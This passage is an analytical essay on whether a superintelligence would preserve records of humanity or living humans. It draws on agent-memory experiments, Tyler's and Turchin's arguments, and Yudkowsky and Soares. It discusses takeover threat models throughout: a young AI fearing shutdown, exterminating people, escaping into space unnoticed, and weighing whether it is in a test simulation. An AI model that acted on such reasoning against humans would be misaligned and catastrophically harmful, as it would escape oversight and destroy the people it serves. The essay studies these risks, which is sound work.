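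Erasing the record of a failure can lead an agent to repeat it. In *AMBER* (2026), web-browsing agents sometimes tried an action that the website rejected. An agent that rewrote its memory at each step usually lost the error message within two steps, and it repeated the rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for an agent that only added to its memory. A record of an error is useful if the agent knows it was an error. Here the website had marked the action as a mistake, whereas Xiong and colleagues' agents stored their mistakes as examples to follow.

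Deletion may not save resources either. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) deleted parts of the working history of two programming agents in 42 ways, over 9,400 runs. In 37 of 42 comparisons, the agents solved about as many problems as they did without deletions, provided the researchers kept the last two steps. But the agents often made up for the deletions by rereading files, which they could do only because the files were still there.

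Pricing also affects whether deleting old steps saves money. Language model companies charge less for text that repeats the start of the previous request, because they can reuse work already done on it. Editing or deleting an old step breaks the match from that point onwards, so the text after it loses the discount. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues estimated that deletion lowered the cost in 26 of the 42 comparisons when every word of input had the same price, but in none when they included the discount.

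The experiments support deletion mainly for agents that cannot date their records, judge their quality or ignore the ones that don't apply. An agent better at these tasks would avoid most of the harm from keeping everything. In Murshed's test without dates, keeping everything lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 65.6 points and the larger one's by 29.5, though two models are too few to establish a trend. Good's theorem describes the extreme case, an agent that can ignore any record and therefore never does worse by having one, provided that getting and keeping it uses no resources.

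A superintelligence might come close to that ideal, but its records would still take up material, need repair and take time to search, and a rival might still steal them. Better technology would let the agent fit more records into each gram, but it would also let the agent do more with a gram used for something else. Improved technology therefore would not clearly favour larger archives.

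## Would a superintelligence keep a record of humanity, and would that protect people?

Tyler's general argument is about records, but many of the people who debated it wanted to know whether humanity would survive. A superintelligence might keep some record of human beings, such as an encyclopedia and a few skeletons, or enough information to rebuild them, or it might keep people alive. It could have a reason to keep the skeletons without having a reason to keep people alive.

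An agent with genomes and libraries could perhaps raise new humans and teach them an old culture. But to bring back a particular person, it would need a detailed record of that person's brain, because the other traces people leave contain far too little information.

### How much matter would it take?

Turchin (2021) wrote *Message to Any Future AI* for AI systems to read, and tries to persuade even a paperclip maximizer that exterminating humanity is against its interests. He gave the essay about a 1% chance of making an unsafe AI safer. He estimates that space habitats for everyone would weigh about 100 billion tonnes, allowing ten tonnes of material per person, including living quarters.

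A commenter who debated the question with him on LessWrong thought that keeping data would be enough. The agent could store everyone's genome and connectome, a map of the connections in the brain, in a few yottabytes. The table compares these options, assuming three yottabytes ($3\times10^{24}$ bytes) for all the data, 1.5 gigabytes per person for the genome alone, the DNA storage density that Erlich and Zielinski achieved, and paperclips of one gram each.

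| What the agent keeps | Mass in tonnes | Paperclips given up |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's genome | 0.00006 | 56 |
| Everyone's genome and connectome | 14 | 14 million |
| Everyone alive, in space habitats | 100 billion | $10^{17}$ |
| The whole Earth | $6\times10^{21}$ | $6\times10^{27}$ |

These figures leave out scanning, energy and repairs, which could easily take more resources than storage. Still, an agent that wanted a record of humanity would have little reason to skimp on storage. But once it had the connectomes, it would need another reason to keep everyone alive, which would take seven billion times as much matter.

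One of Tyler's critics in 2010 thought that preserving the fine details of a civilization, let alone its minds, would be too wasteful even as data for an agent that only wanted to prepare for many kinds of alien. The critic was probably wrong about the waste, at least for storage. Turchin estimates that the Earth is about half of the solid matter within easy reach in the inner solar system, which would be enough for some $10^{28}$ paperclips, so 14 million is a trivial number. But the critic had a point about usefulness, since most of what is in anyone's head has no bearing on aliens. The other complaint from 2010, that museums are a bulky way to store data, counts against keeping the original objects but not scans of them.

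### Human history as evidence about aliens

In 2012 Kaj Sotala was writing a survey of responses to the risk of catastrophe from AI. In the LessWrong post *Wanted*, he asked readers for arguments that AI would always need something humans have. He wanted arguments that destroying humans would mean losing something essentially irreplaceable, not the argument that AIs would gain more by trading with people than by killing them.

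Tyler replied with his argument about aliens. He expected a broad range of superintelligences to preserve and simulate their history, and many to study their origins intensely, so humans would survive as objects of study. He applied this even to an agent that wanted only gold atoms, though he did not claim it for all superintelligences, or even for 99% of those that people are likely to build. His argument differs from the claim that an AI whose final goal was to understand the universe would find humans interesting, because the gold maximizer would value knowledge only as a means to more gold.

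One commenter agreed that such agents would have this motive, but expected the research to use only a tiny share of an interstellar civilization's resources, since each further effort to model aliens would yield fewer useful insights. Even a tiny share could be enough to support the people being studied. By Turchin's figures, habitats for everyone would take less than a hundred-billionth of the solid matter within easy reach.

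Another commenter thought it was a more serious problem that, even if an agent wanted to study humans, a single generation would probably produce more than enough data. Tyler thought the study would last billions of years, because aliens might threaten the agent's existence and humans would be a source of clues about them that was hard to exhaust.

A simple model supports the commenter's view. Suppose an agent wants to know what share of civilizations attack strangers, and starts by treating every possible share as equally likely. If it learns from its records that humanity does attack strangers, its estimate of the share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Watching humans for another billion years cannot raise the estimate further, because humanity is only one civilization. Finding a second, unrelated civilization that behaved the same way would raise it to 3/4.

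The model also partly supports Tyler, since the first case changes the estimate more than the second. An agent that knows of only one natural civilization has a good reason to keep a record of that civilization's main events. It might want more detail too, because knowing why humans attack strangers could help it predict whether a different species would. But it could gather that detail once and store it.

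Tyler's critics also pointed out that even an inexhaustible subject may not be the best use of the agent's resources. One critic listed four alternatives for an agent that wanted to predict aliens:

- It could study other AIs and their history, which would take fewer resources because the AIs would exist anyway. They could also be much more diverse than humans.
- It could design new life forms and use them to test hypotheses, instead of passively analysing a history that happened once.
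- It could study non-human life, which might reveal as much about biological evolution.
- It could simulate or raise a small number of humans and run many different scenarios with them.

Tyler replied that studying only non-human life, or only what came after humans, would leave out some of the most interesting parts of the agent's own origin. He expected the agent to also preserve a large part of the ecosystem, and he mostly welcomed experiments that would create living humans. He conceded that human history would matter less once the agent had met advanced aliens, though he thought an early meeting unlikely. He said he was not overwhelmingly confident in this reasoning.

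The alternatives do not fully replace the record. An experimenter has to choose the starting conditions, so experiments on designed life can show what happens under those conditions but not which conditions nature tends to produce. Human history is evidence about a civilization that nobody designed, and much of it would be impossible to recover once lost. This is a good reason to keep a record of humanity, and perhaps also genomes, which the agent would need to raise humans for its experiments. It is not a reason to keep the people now alive, since the agent could run every experiment on the list after they were dead.

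### Would data do instead of people?

Another participant in 2012 tried to connect records with living minds by arguing that accurate prediction takes many detailed simulations, so a powerful enough AI would have to simulate its own history, including individual human minds. Someone objected that this treats a simulated human as equivalent to a living one. Even a reader who accepts that equivalence might doubt that prediction requires so much detail. Weather forecasters don't simulate every molecule of air, and an agent that wants to know how civilizations behave may not have to simulate every thought.

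A commenter on *Wanted* who had interviewed the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge reported his suggestion that keeping humans is a kind of backup system, because they would eventually build advanced AI again if all the machines disappeared. An archive cannot restart a civilization by itself. But a paperclip maximizer would gain little from sparing people for this reason, because they would be unlikely to build another agent with the goal of making paperclips.

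Vinge also thought that machines would find it very hard to stop depending on living things entirely. That dependence could protect people, but only until the machines found substitutes.

Turchin replied to the proposal to store everyone as data that scanning brains would take a lot of resources for a very young AI. It might have to keep people alive until it was more powerful, and by then their atoms would matter less to it. The other commenter replied that freezing brains or preserving them chemically should take far fewer resources than building apartments in space. Freezing also lets the agent put off the scanning.

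Turchin takes a similar position in his message to future AIs. If an AI must kill humanity, he asks it to do so as late as possible and in a potentially reversible way, by freezing people's brains or at least scanning them. He argues that each person holds a lot of unique information, which an AI might preserve easily but could almost never reconstruct. This argument gives the AI a reason to scan people before they die, but not to let them live once it has scanned them.

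The agent also might not wait. When it is young, it is least able to scan people and has the most reason to fear them, because they might switch it off. Turchin accepts that a young AI would care far more about this danger than about using their atoms. He replies that trying to kill people would make them resist harder, and that an AI that had made itself indestructible would no longer need to kill them. If he is right, people might survive the early period because attacking them was risky and unnecessary, rather than because of anything they knew.

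### A 2 percent risk

In the LessWrong discussion, Turchin estimated how much safer an AI would be if it preserved humans. He thought that a young AI should give at least a 10% chance to being inside a simulation, whose owners might be testing how it treats people, and about a 10% chance to meeting aliens. In each case, he gave a 10% chance that having preserved humans would make some difference. Adding the two gives

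$$0.1\times0.1+0.1\times0.1=0.02,$$

so he concluded that preserving humans removes about a 2% risk to the AI's survival.

If this is right, the paperclip maximizer should build the habitats. The habitats would use material that could make $10^{17}$ paperclips, while the maximizer could lose at least the $1.2\times10^{28}$ paperclips it could otherwise make from matter within easy reach. The habitats would be worth building if they lowered the chance of losing everything by one in 120 billion. Turchin's estimate is over two billion times as high.

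However, the estimate is weaker than it looks, because all four probabilities are guesses. "Some difference" also includes differences much smaller than that between survival and destruction, so the risk removed should be below 2% even if the guesses are sound. The other commenter doubted that an AI would see things this way when it had to decide, whatever the true risk was.

The two halves of the estimate also support different conclusions. An agent worried about a test of its kindness has a reason to keep people alive, and probably to treat them well, since keeping only a record of them would be poor evidence of kindness. This reason would apply even if human history held no useful information. Aliens might judge the agent by how it treated its makers, which would give it the same reason. But they might instead want to buy information about humans, and then a record could be enough.

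If tiny probabilities are enough to justify the habitats, tiny probabilities against them matter too. The people in the habitats might build a rival AI, or the owners of the simulation might be testing how efficiently the agent makes paperclips. Turchin answers that the two sides are not symmetrical, because the agent can spare people now and kill them later, but it cannot undo killing them. Turchin also argues that the agent can make the risk from living people as small as it likes.

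This is the same advantage an agent gets by keeping the river log until it learns more. Waiting is a good answer to the fear of rebellion if the agent is strong enough to hold people safely. It works less well for the concern that the agent is in a simulation, because the agent may never learn what the simulation's owners want, and they might end the test while it waits.

Turchin also argued that an AI gains less and less from killing people as it grows. He thought that once it had surrounded the Sun with light collectors, leaving a gap for the Earth would reduce its resources by only about a trillionth. The true share is nearer one part in two billion, which is still very small. The other commenter objected that the absolute loss matters, not the fraction, and that a more advanced AI could do more with the same resources.

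The commenter is right that a paperclip maximizer that gives up $10^{17}$ clips loses the same amount whether it has a planet's worth or a galaxy's worth of others. But if preserving people protects the agent against losing everything, the benefit grows with the amount it has to lose. Turchin's argument therefore gets stronger as the agent expands, as long as the risk of losing everything doesn't shrink at the same time.

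### Humanity as a source of complexity

A speculative essay on LessWrong goes further than Tyler and argues that nearly all superintelligences would leave humanity alone. The argument runs as follows:

1. Learning is a form of compression, in which an agent finds patterns in the world and stores them compactly.
2. Better compression gives more accurate beliefs, which help with any goal, so every superintelligence will want to improve it.
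3. A simulation only unpacks patterns that the agent already has, so the agent has to find new ones in the outside world.
4. Most of the universe is empty or simple, and human civilization is the richest known source of complexity.
5. Interfering with people would contaminate the patterns they produce. Once a superintelligence is secure, it will therefore preserve humanity and disturb it as little as possible.

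In the essay's example, a paperclip maximizer expects it may someday meet a screwdriver maximizer spreading from the other direction. Any pattern in human life might help the paperclip maximizer win, so destroying humanity would be like destroying its own training data. It might even escape into space unnoticed, leaving part of itself behind to watch people.

If this argument worked, it would support keeping people alive and free, a much stronger conclusion than Tyler's argument can support. The step about simulation is consistent with the data processing inequality, but it leaves out that an agent can still work out new consequences of what it already knows, as MuZero did with its old games.

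The step from complexity to usefulness is much weaker. A log of random coin tosses is as complex as a log can be, but it is useless. After a few centuries of close observation, a paperclip maximizer might reasonably expect the next century of human life to add very little useful information.

A reader of the essay asked how likely it was that a flourishing society of happy humans was the best possible arrangement of molecules for generating novelty. An agent might get more novelty from humans it forced to be creative, from a more compliant species it engineered, or from a carefully designed chaotic device. The reply was that interference contaminates the data, much as text from other language models contaminates a language model's training data. That would be a problem for an agent that wanted to know how humans behave when left alone, but it is less clear why an agent looking for any useful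 pattern should care whether the source was natural.

The essay also cites as evidence that people, as they have become more powerful, have started to protect wild places, leave isolated islanders alone and sterilize Mars probes. But people have also destroyed a great deal of complexity, and those who protect it often value it for its own sake, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a paperclip maximizer would do. The essay's comparison of humanity to the silver mine at Potosí is also unfortunate, because Spain worked that mine with forced labour.

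### Would the people who were kept live well?

The commenter who expected a small research programme in 2012 also warned that being useful to science would not protect anyone's quality of life or lifespan, whether they lived in a simulation, as a brain in a vat, or in a staged world like that of *The Truman Show*. The commenter expected short lives and poor conditions because an agent that wanted to reproduce history accurately would have to include the hunger and disease. Another participant gave the example of the Blight, a malevolent superintelligence in one of Vinge's novels, which also needed intelligent beings.

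The 2025 post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues against hoping that AI will need people. It claims that people are safer if they are useless to a superintelligence, provided that it cares about them at least slightly. Factory-farmed animals suffer as a side effect of processes that extract something valuable from them. A technologically mature superintelligence would have no practical use for humanity, so it would have no such reason to make people's lives worse. If Tyler is right that people are useful, a superintelligence may have a reason to keep them alive, but in a laboratory.

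A commenter on *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, a later attempt to give AI reasons to preserve humanity, had a similar worry. The commenter thought that arguments relying on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff might persuade an AI to keep people alive without persuading it to give them lives worth living. Such arguments could lower the risk of extinction but raise the risk of suffering on a vast scale, though the commenter was not confident that they would change either. Another commenter, playing an AI that cared nothing for humans, admitted that keeping them around might be helpful in the long run. An AI could keep humans for that possible future use whether or not they were happy.

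In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, a page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they expect a superintelligence to learn about the world without anything like human curiosity, much as a chess program wins without feeling determined to win. Even if it were drawn to interesting things, they think it could almost certainly make more interesting minds than ours out of the same matter.

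Yudkowsky and Soares think it very unlikely that an AI would care specifically about preserving its history and keep people alive for that purpose. This does not answer Tyler, whose agent cares about history only as a source of useful predictions, but their next point does, because it applies to an AI with any reason to preserve its history. Such an AI might keep human brains in amber, or a digital file of where people's atoms used to be, and neither would leave anyone alive and well.

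Yudkowsky and Soares do not rule out that some record of humanity would survive. The most plausible story they know in which people live on after superintelligence begins with such a record. The AI keeps records of the humans it has killed, spreads through space, and meets aliens who have their own superintelligence. The aliens buy a copy of the records and run digital humans for their own purposes. Those digital humans could debate whether everyone had technically died, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not regard this as a happy ending.

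Turchin also suggested that an AI might trade information about humans with alien AIs, or sell it to a benevolent one. A buyer that wanted to recreate humans would need a record detailed enough to do it, so the prospect of a sale is a reason to keep more than a rough history. The price would depend partly on whether the buyer could tell a true record from a forgery, and a superintelligence could probably forge a convincing record of a whole planet. In any case, the seller could hand over the data without keeping anyone alive, and would have no reason to care what the buyer did with it.

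Rebuilding people might not save the ones who had died, either. In the discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, one participant said a stingy superintelligence could bring humanity back from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs pretending to be humans to raise the first generation. Humanity would have a future, but everyone now alive would be dead. Another participant said that even a copy with similar memories would be more like a twin than a continuation of the same person. People who disagree about whether a copy is the same person will also disagree about whether a perfect scan protects anyone.

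The post's own reason for hope concerns the AI's final goals. Training on human writing might leave an AI with a slight concern for people, like the concern most humans would presumably feel for an existing civilization of intelligent octopuses. That might be enough for the AI to let humanity survive if doing so took almost none of its resources. This is a reason to keep people alive, and it would hold even if they had nothing left to teach the AI.

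A sceptical commenter answered with an analogy of Yudkowsky's. To an AI that had enclosed the Sun, the sunlight that reaches Earth would be a tiny share of its wealth, equivalent to about $90 of a $200 billion fortune. Strangers cannot expect a billionaire to give them $90. The commenter admitted that billionaires do sometimes pay to preserve the past. Jeff Bezos paid to raise Apollo 11 rocket engines from the ocean floor and gave them to the Smithsonian. But people who depend on such generosity cannot choose what they receive, and the commenter thought they might be given storage space for a brain scan.
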